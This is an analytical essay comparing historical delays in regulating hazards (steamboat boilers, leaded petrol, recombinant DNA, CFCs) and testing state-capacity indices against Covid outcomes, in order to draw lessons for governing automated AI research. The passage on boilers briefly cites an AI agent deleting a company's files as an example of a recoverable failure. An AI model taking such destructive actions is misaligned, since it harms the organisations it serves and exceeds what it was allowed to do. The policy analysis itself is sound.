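John Burke's 1966 study, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, presents this as a story of progress. In Burke's account, the unregulated system failed, and public anger and expert advice gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues tested part of this story with new estimates of how many people travelled and how far. Averaging their yearly figures for the western rivers gives:

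| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before the first Act | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1852, between the Acts | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, after the second Act | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 Act cut explosions by about 65%, but that the 1838 Act had no detectable effect. They allowed for the age of the boats, how crowded they were, and the fall in the explosion rate since the 1820s as builders improved boilers and crews gained experience. Without these adjustments, the two Acts look equally effective, because explosions fell by about three quarters after each.

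Even that benefit might have been partly temporary. Compared with a projection of what would have happened without the second Act, the actual rate was 77% lower in 1853 but only 42% lower in 1860. The projection is rough. An important safety device, a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, became common just before 1852, so some of the improvement attributed to the Act may be due to the pump. Langlois and colleagues suspect that government research saved more lives than regulation did.

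Burke was therefore right that the second Act helped, but boats had been getting safer without effective regulation. Passengers would hardly have noticed, because travel on the western rivers grew 40-fold between 1825 and 1852, so there were more explosions to read about even as each journey became safer. Death counts also varied. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed, while Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

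Congress failed to agree on a steamboat safety law until 1838. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's paper, describes opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about what caused explosions, and serious doubts about whether the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property. Once passed, the law was poorly enforced and slow to be corrected. People criticised it almost immediately, but Congress took 14 years to replace it, and in that time about 150 explosions on western boats killed some 1,560 people. Lack of capacity was the larger problem, since the country had no competent inspectors and few engineers who understood steam. The Franklin Institute's report could have helped, but there were only 500 copies, apart from a serial version in the institute's journal. In 1849 the Patent Office included long extracts in its own report and printed 10,000 copies.

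Learning from boiler accidents worked, though many people died, because the accidents were frequent, similar and small enough for society to recover from. An average explosion killed about ten people. Some failures of automated AI research would be like this, such as an agent deleting a company's files, and regulators could improve their rules after each one. This method would not work if the first accident were irreversible.

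### Leaded petrol and the warning of 1925

In 1921 General Motors chemists discovered that tetraethyl lead made car engines run better, as Chemistry World recounts. Companies were adding it to petrol by the following year. In 1924 workers exposed to it at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to fall ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a medical review, reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly and then resumed.

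The physiologist Yandell Henderson foresaw a much larger danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his April 1925 speech, in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". He said the question was whether the government would follow scientific advice or let profit override everything else. The following month he testified at a federal hearing on the additive. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead.

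For most of that time, the industry was in charge of finding out whether its product was safe. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that it paid for most of the research on lead and health, and that some scientists couldn't publish without its approval. Nearly all studies on the subject from before the early 1970s were favourable to the industry. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first American health rule on leaded petrol, so they are hardly neutral, but the pattern they describe would mislead even an honest official who read the literature carefully.

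AI developers also control much of the evidence about their own research, so a government that relies on them has the same weakness. That doesn't mean they are hiding a known danger, as they also publish figures that make people worry.

Before 1970 no American agency had a clear duty to protect the public from environmental hazards. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the work on leaded petrol to Bridbord and Hanson, largely because nobody else was available. Both were in their first full-time jobs. An industry lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. The main manufacturer sued, and Bridbord was questioned under oath for two days. Industry representatives told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential nutrient.

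The EPA proposed its rule in February 1972 and issued it in December 1973, after a court had given it 30 days to decide. It issued the rule during an oil embargo, when drivers were queuing for petrol and senior officials said removing lead was politically impossible. The industry had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. One small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. Court challenges continued until March 1976, so the table dates the effect to that year.

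The first rule came 49 years after the warning, but very little of that time was spent writing it. Going from proposal to final rule took 22 months, including a complete rewrite. (Even that would be slow for AI, as METR's time horizon would grow about 70-fold in 22 months at its current rate.) Later measures went further, and by 1999–2002 the share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood was 98% lower than in the late 1970s.

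The government failed mainly at deciding, and mainly because it lacked prudence. In 1925 it knew that the compound had killed workers and that Henderson, a serious scientist, expected it to poison the public. Henderson had no proof, and even in 1972 the evidence of harm at low exposures was thin and Hanson struggled to find scientists who would support the rule in public. But the government could have kept the additive off the market until independent researchers had studied it, and drivers would have lost only some engine performance. The missing agency was a gap in capacity, but Congress had known how to create an inspection service since 1852.

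The EPA issued its rule on leaded petrol before it was certain of the harm, interpreting the Clean Air Act as allowing sensible precautions without irrefutable evidence. An equivalent law for AI would let a regulator restrict automated research on strong grounds for concern, before anyone had been hurt, though the regulator would sometimes stop harmless work.

Other countries took much longer. According to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a statement by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, when a partnership of governments, companies and campaigners set out to end it. By then the danger was well known, and capacity had become a bigger part of the problem. Governments needed technical advice and better refineries, and had to overcome local oil dealers and lead producers. In Ghana, tests that found high levels of lead in people's blood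 strengthened the government's resolve. UNEP estimates that banning leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's speech.

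## Gene splicing and the ozone layer: rules that came sooner

Governments don't always need half a century to act on a warning. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some of their own experiments about a year after scientists raised the alarm at a conference, and the United States banned most uses of CFC gases in spray cans four years after two chemists warned that they could damage the ozone layer. Both steps came before anyone could identify a person whom either technology had hurt. These two cases are a good starting point for anyone who doubts premise 4, that institutions now fall below the standard they need.

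### An experiment that waited

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, described her next experiment to a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was horrified. He told Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, that he feared escaped bacteria might spread a cancer gene from person to person. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to the historian Doogab Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. After talking to colleagues, he put the experiment off.

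In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told another conference about a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Berg later said the technique had become simple enough for a high-school science project. The audience was excited and then worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy formed a committee chaired by Berg.

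In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for making toxins or resisting antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the postponement might prevent some worthwhile research from ever happening. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

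### From Asilomar to the guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Some lawyers, officials and journalists came too. The discussions were heated, and the organisers doubted until the end that the group would agree on anything. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research hurt someone. This frightened many participants, and the next day the group voted overwhelmingly to resume most of the work with safeguards.

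The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the participants' agreement that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to wear a lab coat and not eat at the bench. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks, showers and filtered air, as well as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

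The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines. NIH (1976) issued them on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, and made them stricter than the conference had proposed. They applied only to NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies then adopted them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that although the guidelines were not law, an agency could enforce them through its funding.

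The first binding rule came three years after the warning, if the warning dates from the 1973 conference. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists".

NIH was much slower to correct its mistakes. The guidelines needed revision within six months, partly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had too little help from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. After public hearings, lawsuits and a complete rewrite, the new version took effect in January 1979, thirty months after the original. It exempted many harmless experiments and allowed for regular changes. An emergency rule on automated AI research would probably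 contain mistakes too, so it should state from the start who can change it and how.

### Why the scientists complied

Katja Grace's (2015) case study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference*, examines why the 1974 pause worked even though nobody enforced it. The field was small, and many of its most respected scientists had signed the letter. The signatories had kept the list of experiments to be paused short, partly so that others would accept it. The pause also lasted only seven months, and researchers could do other work in the meantime.

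Many scientists also feared that outsiders would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. When NIH later made its guidelines a condition of funding, few academic biologists could ignore them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* likewise finds that private actors are more likely to restrain themselves when their field is small, respected scientists support the effort and the government looks ready to step in. It found only six cases that seemed at all similar to AI, including Asilomar, and calls such cases rare.

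The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, but David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, told Grace that everyone in the industry obeyed them. Companies had more money to spend on safety than universities. Academics did not always comply once there was a valuable prize. According to Yi, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

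Scientists were also poor judges of the risks of their own work. Berg and others noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own research. AI companies that assess the risks of their own models have a much larger financial reason to explain away concerns.

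### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding biological weapons and the ethics of genetically engineering people from discussion. Berg later explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. Governments were dealing with it separately, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

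The meeting also paid little attention to commerce. Its participants recognised that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but left those for later. Stanford had already applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew about it. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Congress considered 12 bills on DNA research in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have covered companies, but passed none. Some cities did act. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper that Harvard was planning a laboratory for this research. The city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and asked a board of residents, including clerical workers and doctors, what the rules should be. The board recommended stricter rules than NIH's. By 2024 ninety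 communities in the Boston area had rules of their own, according to Robin Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Biotechnology companies came to like such rules because the rules helped them predict where they could safely build.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-governance won scientists freedom in the short run but eventually led to distrust. Other historians Yi cites object that a narrow group treated the matter as a technical question. Stanley Cohen, who had worked with Boyer on the technique, criticized the conference from the opposite side, describing it as "a sort of witch hunt" in which people were afraid to disagree.

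Baltimore and Berg both thought that sticking to scientific questions made agreement possible, and they were probably right. But a meeting on recursive self-improvement that excluded commerce and weapons would miss most of the problem. Companies automate AI research largely because they expect to profit from it, and governments care about it partly for military reasons.

Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so it is also hard to tell whether Asilomar's precautions would have worked against a serious danger. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes brief stomach aches, the precautions remove half the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. Asilomar shows that a profession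 can stop and think before anyone gets hurt, but not that it can contain something dangerous.

### A hole in the sky

The ozone layer was in real danger. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had replaced poisonous or flammable chemicals in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and scientists had estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of it would cause an extra 7,000 cases of skin cancer a year.

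The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, describes what followed. A senior executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". American consumers still took it seriously and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate anything it could "reasonably" expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. In 1978 the agency banned CFCs in most spray cans, at little cost to anyone. The United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use.

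Other countries were slower to act. The European Community thought the science too weak to justify the cost. In Britain, which exported CFCs, the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries heavily influenced the government. Even the American government lost interest for a few years after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. In 1983 it began asking the world to copy its ban on CFC sprays, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans refused, and by 1985 their leaders were accusing the United States of scaremongering.

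In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The "hole" drew public attention and changed the negotiations. DuPont backed an international freeze on emissions in 1986, after making progress on substitutes. In September 1987, at a meeting of more than sixty countries in Montreal, negotiators agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. This was a compromise between the 95% cut the United States had proposed and the freeze the Europeans wanted. Three years later governments agreed to a complete phase-out.

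The international rule came 13 years after the warning, and only about two years after the discovery of the hole. Counting from the 1930s, when companies began selling CFCs, the governance lag was more than fifty years, about as long as for leaded petrol in the United States. But for most of that time nobody suspected that CFCs were harmful, so politicians were not responsible for that part of the delay.

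### Why Montreal did better than Kyoto

By 2007, 183 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which was meant to limit greenhouse gases, did much worse. The United States refused to ratify it, China and India did not have to cut their emissions, and many countries with targets were missing them.

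Sunstein explains the difference mainly by what the United States expected to gain and lose. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, at 1985 prices. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, the expected benefits would have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. By contrast, prominent analyses of Kyoto suggested that it would cost Americans more than they gained, even if every party complied.

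The estimated benefits of the ozone treaty depended on a projection of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, which is too far ahead for the exact figures to be taken seriously. Sunstein's argument holds as long as officials believed something close to them. Reagan's advisers were divided over strong controls until his Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

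The United States therefore had good reason to act on ozone whatever other countries did, at least at first. This meant ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking an agreement even though all would be better off if everyone kept it. In the long run, however, the United States still needed other countries to act. Projections at the time put the loss of the ozone layer by 2100 at 50% if no country acted, 49% if only the United States did, and 1.2% under the protocol.

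The economist Scott Barrett, whose figures Sunstein uses, puts more weight on enforcement and on the danger that polluting factories would move to countries outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this through trade sanctions. It also gave poorer countries a ten-year delay, and rich countries set up a fund, initially $400 million, to help them. DuPont wanted broad participation too, since it had little reason to develop expensive substitutes if foreign rivals could keep selling CFCs.

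Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, objects that cost-benefit analysis can't be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that far more kinds of activity cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. The second objection helps explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded. A few large chemical companies could replace one family of products and make money from the replacement, whereas cutting greenhouse gases meant changing how whole countries produced electricity, grew food and travelled.

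### What went with a short delay

The table compares these cases with nuclear weapons, steamboat boilers and leaded petrol. The delay runs from the warning to the first binding rule.

| Case | Delay in years | Harm people could see before the rule | What the main opponents stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 3 | None | Some time and freedom in research |
| CFCs in spray cans (US) | 4 | None | A product that was already losing customers |
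| CFCs (international) | 13 | The ozone hole | A market in which they could sell substitutes |
| Nuclear weapons (international) | 19 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Military security |
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 22 | Frequent fatal explosions | Money and control over their boats |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 49 | Poisoned workers | A very profitable product |

The delay before a rule seems to have depended more on how much the people who could block it expected to lose than on how visible the harm was or how few producers there were. In the quick cases, those people lost little or found a way to gain. Boilers killed people in public for 22 years before Congress passed a weak law, while biologists accepted rules on a danger that nobody had observed. Leaded petrol had few producers, and they used their position to resist.

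### How much of this applies to AI

Recursive self-improvement shares some of the features that helped in those cases. Only a handful of frontier developers do the most advanced work, so a rule would have to bind only a few companies at first. When Grace compared AI with Asilomar in 2015, AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk, but respected scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are now calling for governments to prepare. Grace also found that the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, whereas people worried about AI were preparing for something at least 15 years away. That difference has mostly disappeared now that companies are automating AI research.

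The largest obstacle is what a company could lose by holding back. Berg's colleagues gave up a few experiments for seven months. A company that restricted automated research could keep selling its existing models, but it would risk falling behind on the next one, and it has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspected that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar harder today, even in biology.

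A government might see the choice as more like the one over the Montreal Protocol if it believed that automated research at its own companies could cause a catastrophe at home. It would then have a reason to impose safeguards whatever other countries did. But the safeguards would not protect it from an accident abroad, and a rival might get ahead while they were in place. Officials have no estimate of the costs and benefits that they trust as much as Reagan's advisers trusted theirs, and producing a credible one could do more to bring about an agreement than another general warning.

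AI also has no visible warning sign like the ozone hole. A dangerous acceleration might look like good news from outside, with better products and higher profits, until something went badly wrong. Cheating is harder to detect too. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, which is how they discovered in 2018 that someone was releasing a banned one. Automated research leaves no such trace, and it takes place inside data centres that also do ordinary work.

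There might also be no time for a second attempt. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol three years after signing it, and NIH revised its guidelines after 30 months. The quickest effective response in any of these cases was the biologists' pause, which began 13 months after the 1973 conference. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about twelvefold in 13 months.

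### How far to trust the pattern

With so few cases, it is easy to find a pattern that means nothing. Treat ozone as one case and there are five, two quick and three slow. Now take a feature that has no influence at all and is present or absent in each case as if by the toss of a coin. There are 32 possible outcomes, and in two of them the feature separates the quick cases from the slow ones perfectly. Grace lists eleven factors that people have said mattered at Asilomar. If eleven features were all irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would still separate the cases perfectly is

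1 − (30/32)^11 ≈ 0.51,

or about even. The pattern in what opponents stood to lose is more believable than this, because there is an obvious reason for it and Kyoto fits it too. But it is easy to decide that opponents had little to lose once we know that they gave in.

The choice of cases is another problem. People study Asilomar and Montreal because they are famous successes, and leaded petrol because it was a scandal. A regulator who quietly prevents an accident may leave nothing for historians to write about, which makes institutions look worse than they are. But some apparent successes were luck, and recombinant DNA would probably have been safe without the guidelines. Ozone is unusual because scientists could estimate what would have happened without a treaty.

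For AI, even the date of the warning is unclear. The world has had 61 years to prepare if the warning was I. J. Good's 1965 argument, but only a year or two if it was the first convincing evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

### What surviving nuclear weapons tells us

In the MIRI essay on civilisational competence, Luke Muehlhauser is not persuaded by the more hopeful argument that perhaps we should worry less about AI because humanity has avoided an all-out nuclear war. Someone in 1950 might have predicted that humanity was not competent enough to avoid one for half a century, but it did. A simple calculation shows that this record is little reason for comfort.

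Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without a war is 0.99^80, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it is 0.999^80, or about 92%. Survival is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, while someone who began by thinking the higher one four times as likely should still think it about twice as likely.

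Eighty years of peace are strong evidence against a very high risk of war. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of going that long without war would be less than 2%. But the record can't rule out a yearly risk of 1%, which adds up to a 63% chance of war over a century.

The calculation also assumes that someone would be alive to count the failures. Anyone looking back will find that their own species has survived, because extinction would have left no one to look. This matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, than for a disaster that would leave none.

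The record for AI is even shorter, and the yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant while the technology changes every month. Near misses are more informative because they happen more often than disasters. Anyone estimating the danger from nuclear weapons learns more from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and from how officers caught them, than from the fact that no war followed.

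## Measuring capacity with indices, and how they fared in Covid-19

Several organisations try to measure how capable governments are by scoring nearly every country. The scores cover most of today's governments, which a handful of historical cases can't do. If the scores predicted how well governments handle an emergency, they would be a convenient way to test premise 4, that institutions now fall below the standard they need. Covid-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether such scores predict performance, because an index of pandemic preparedness came out in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic began.

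### How researchers score governments

The World Bank has published its Worldwide Governance Indicators since 1999. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which covers more than 200 economies. Each gets separate scores for political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, control of corruption, and "voice and accountability", which is roughly how far citizens can choose and question their government. The Bank combines 35 existing sources, which record what households, companies and experts think of each government.

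Opinions are useful evidence because corruption rarely leaves a paper trail, and a country can have excellent laws that its police ignore. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a government can't easily raise an opinion-based score by passing a law just to satisfy the index. But they concede that ideology, expectations and recent events affect people's opinions. Respondents may also rate a rich country highly because they assume that rich countries are well run.

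Opinions are less useful for measuring a government's capacity to manage AI, because hardly anyone has seen a government inspect an AI company's research. The score for regulatory quality might even mislead, since it covers a government's ability to make rules "that promote private sector development". A regulator that stopped a profitable company from training a dangerous model could lower its country's score.

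Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, estimate state capacity as a single quantity. They look at whether a state can raise revenue, keep order by force and run a competent administration. In *The State Capacity Dataset*, which documents the estimates, they list 21 indicators of these abilities. They treat capacity as something nobody can observe directly, much as a school might treat mathematical ability, and infer it from the indicators it ought to affect. In the simplest version of this method,

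indicator j = a_j + b_j × capacity + error,

where a_j is a constant and b_j is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity. Researchers estimate every b_j and every country's capacity together, by finding the hidden quantity that best explains why the indicators rise and fall together. The estimates, which Our World in Data (2026) republishes, cover 177 countries from 1960 to 2015. They therefore end two years before Google researchers published the transformer.

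### Circular scores and misleading averages

In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor and colleagues criticise scholars for often inferring a state's capacity from what its policies achieve, the circular reasoning that Lindvall and Teorell warned about. One prominent scholar, for example, uses high vaccination rates as a sign of administrative ability. That measure could hardly explain why some countries vaccinated more people against Covid. Brambor and colleagues also criticise an early version of Hanson and Sigman's estimates for mixing policy outcomes with more direct evidence of capacity.

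Hanson and Sigman's method also gives most weight to indicators that correlate with one another. A government's ability to inspect data centres probably has little to do with how well it collects taxes, so an indicator of that ability would get little weight, however much the ability mattered during an intelligence explosion.

A single total can also hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a good outcome requires a country to do five things: see a problem in time, decide what to do, enforce the decision, coordinate with others and correct its mistakes. Country A has a 90% chance of doing each of the first four, but only a 10% chance of correcting its mistakes. Country B has a 70% chance of doing each of the five. A has the higher average, 74% against 70%, but if the five chances are independent, A has about a 7% chance of a good outcome (0.9^4 × 0.1) and B has about a 17% chance (0.7^5).

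The World Bank chooses not to add up its six scores because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, the total would be too broad to interpret. The scores also correlate partly because many sources are used for more than one of them.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security created the Global Health Security Index to find gaps in countries' defences against epidemics. They used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100. The index has six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients, keeping international commitments, and the "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is and how much people trust it. Researchers checked, for example, laboratories, hospital capacity and whether a country practised its emergency plans.

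The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Within months, both had lost far more people to Covid than many countries with much lower scores.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, compared countries' scores on both measures with their Covid deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and a useful index should have a negative correlation with deaths. The Global Health Security index had a weak positive correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have slightly more deaths. For the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the correlation was 0.37. The two sets of scores agreed closely with each other (r = 0.82), but this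 agreement was not evidence that either could predict deaths.

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) reported that most published attempts to assess the index had likewise found that it failed its first real test.

But the results depended on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom through the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed (r = −0.55). Perhaps the countries with high scores had outbreaks sooner because they had more travellers, and their preparations took time to work. But the group was small and fairly similar, and the reversal could have other causes.

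### What mattered in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues published a much larger test, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, in the *Lancet* in 2022. They estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, allowing for deaths that official counts had missed, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died.

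They then removed the effects of conditions that a government could not quickly change. For infections, these included the season, altitude, population density and national income. For deaths among the infected, they included age, obesity, smoking and air pollution. They then tested whether the remaining differences were associated with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health care, and ten political and social conditions.

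None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful association with either outcome, and neither did the health care measures or a government effectiveness score that came partly from the World Bank. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low on preparedness but did comparatively well on both outcomes.

Countries where more people trusted the government had fewer infections, and especially those where more people said that "most people can be trusted". Bollyky and colleagues calculated the effect of raising trust in every country to at least the level in Denmark, where it was higher than in about three quarters of countries. If trust was the cause, the world would have had 13% fewer infections with Danish levels of trust in government and 40% fewer with Danish levels of trust in other people.

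That assumption is doubtful, because low trust often goes with inequality and corruption, which could have affected infections in other ways. Trust also had no clear association with how many infected people died. The estimates behind the study were rough, implying almost one infection per person in Afghanistan and one per thousand people in China. Even with all the background conditions included, about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

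The finding about trust may not apply to AI, because controlling a virus requires millions of people to stay at home, wear masks or get vaccinated, while controlling automated AI research would require cooperation from a few companies. Trust among those companies, their regulators and rival governments would matter more than public trust.

Bollyky and colleagues also partly defend the indices, arguing that their purpose was to help countries find gaps, not to predict the death toll of a particular pandemic, and that a laboratory that made little difference to Covid might matter greatly in the next outbreak. This is fair, but it also means that nobody should cite a high score as evidence that a country will cope.

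### Correcting for age and missing deaths

A well-prepared country can report a high Covid death rate for reasons unrelated to its response. It probably counts its dead more carefully. It is also usually rich, so it has a larger share of old people, who are far more likely to die of Covid. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*.

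They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They then calculated how many Covid deaths each country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate, and divided one figure by the other:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ (u_i × p_i).

Here u_i is the American Covid death rate in age group i, p_i is the number of people in that age group in the country, and Σ means adding up over all the age groups.

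Suppose that Covid killed 1% of Americans over 70 and 0.05% of younger ones. At those rates, a country of ten million with a million people over 70 would have 10,000 + 4,500 = 14,500 deaths. A younger country of the same size, with only 200,000 people over 70, would have 2,000 + 4,900 = 6,900. If each country actually had 14,500 deaths, the ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 1 in the older country and 2.1 in the younger one.

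Before correcting for age, Ledesma and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between preparedness and excess deaths (r = 0.11). After the correction, it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. When they also adjusted for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

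A correlation of −0.39 is modest. If scores and death ratios followed a bell-shaped pattern, and we picked two countries at random, the one with the higher score would have the lower death ratio with probability

0.5 + arcsin(0.39)/π ≈ 0.63,

or 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The result that allows for income is also weaker than it looks. Its p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if there were none, was 0.0015. Ledesma and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.0009 because they were testing 57 associations, and this result did not meet it. They could reasonably reply that the overall score was their main test. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers came from NTI, which helped create the index. That doesn't make them wrong, but their conclusion that the study "confirms" the value of preparedness is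 too strong.

Some of the measures most specific to emergencies had almost no correlation with deaths (−0.03 for emergency response operations and −0.12 for practising response plans). Government effectiveness had the strongest correlation in the study, at −0.60. The index seems to have predicted deaths best where it measured how well a country was run in general.

### Why the studies disagree

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies the corrections in sequence to one set of countries. It compares death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case, adjusting for income. In the reported data, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate 1.03 times as high. Correcting for missing data changed this to 0.93, and correcting for age as well changed it to 0.90. The direction of the association therefore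 depended on the corrections, although the 95% interval for the last figure ran from 0.81 to 1.00, and 1.00 would mean no effect.

But these corrections can't explain why Ledesma and colleagues disagree with Bollyky and colleagues, who had also allowed for age and missing deaths. One difference is that Bollyky and colleagues separated infections from deaths among the infected. If preparedness helped a little with each, the effect might show up in total deaths but be too small to detect in either measure alone. Bollyky and colleagues also removed the effects of obesity, smoking and other health conditions, which Ledesma and colleagues did not. Some of the apparent benefit of preparedness in their 2023 study might be due to better underlying health.

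The source of the death estimates matters too. Both teams used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the association with the overall score disappeared. They point out that those estimates rely more on reported Covid deaths, which could bring back the undercounting they were trying to remove. They may be right, but then the case for the index depends on which model best estimates deaths in countries with poor records.

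*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this guesswork by limiting its analysis to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the association weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group.

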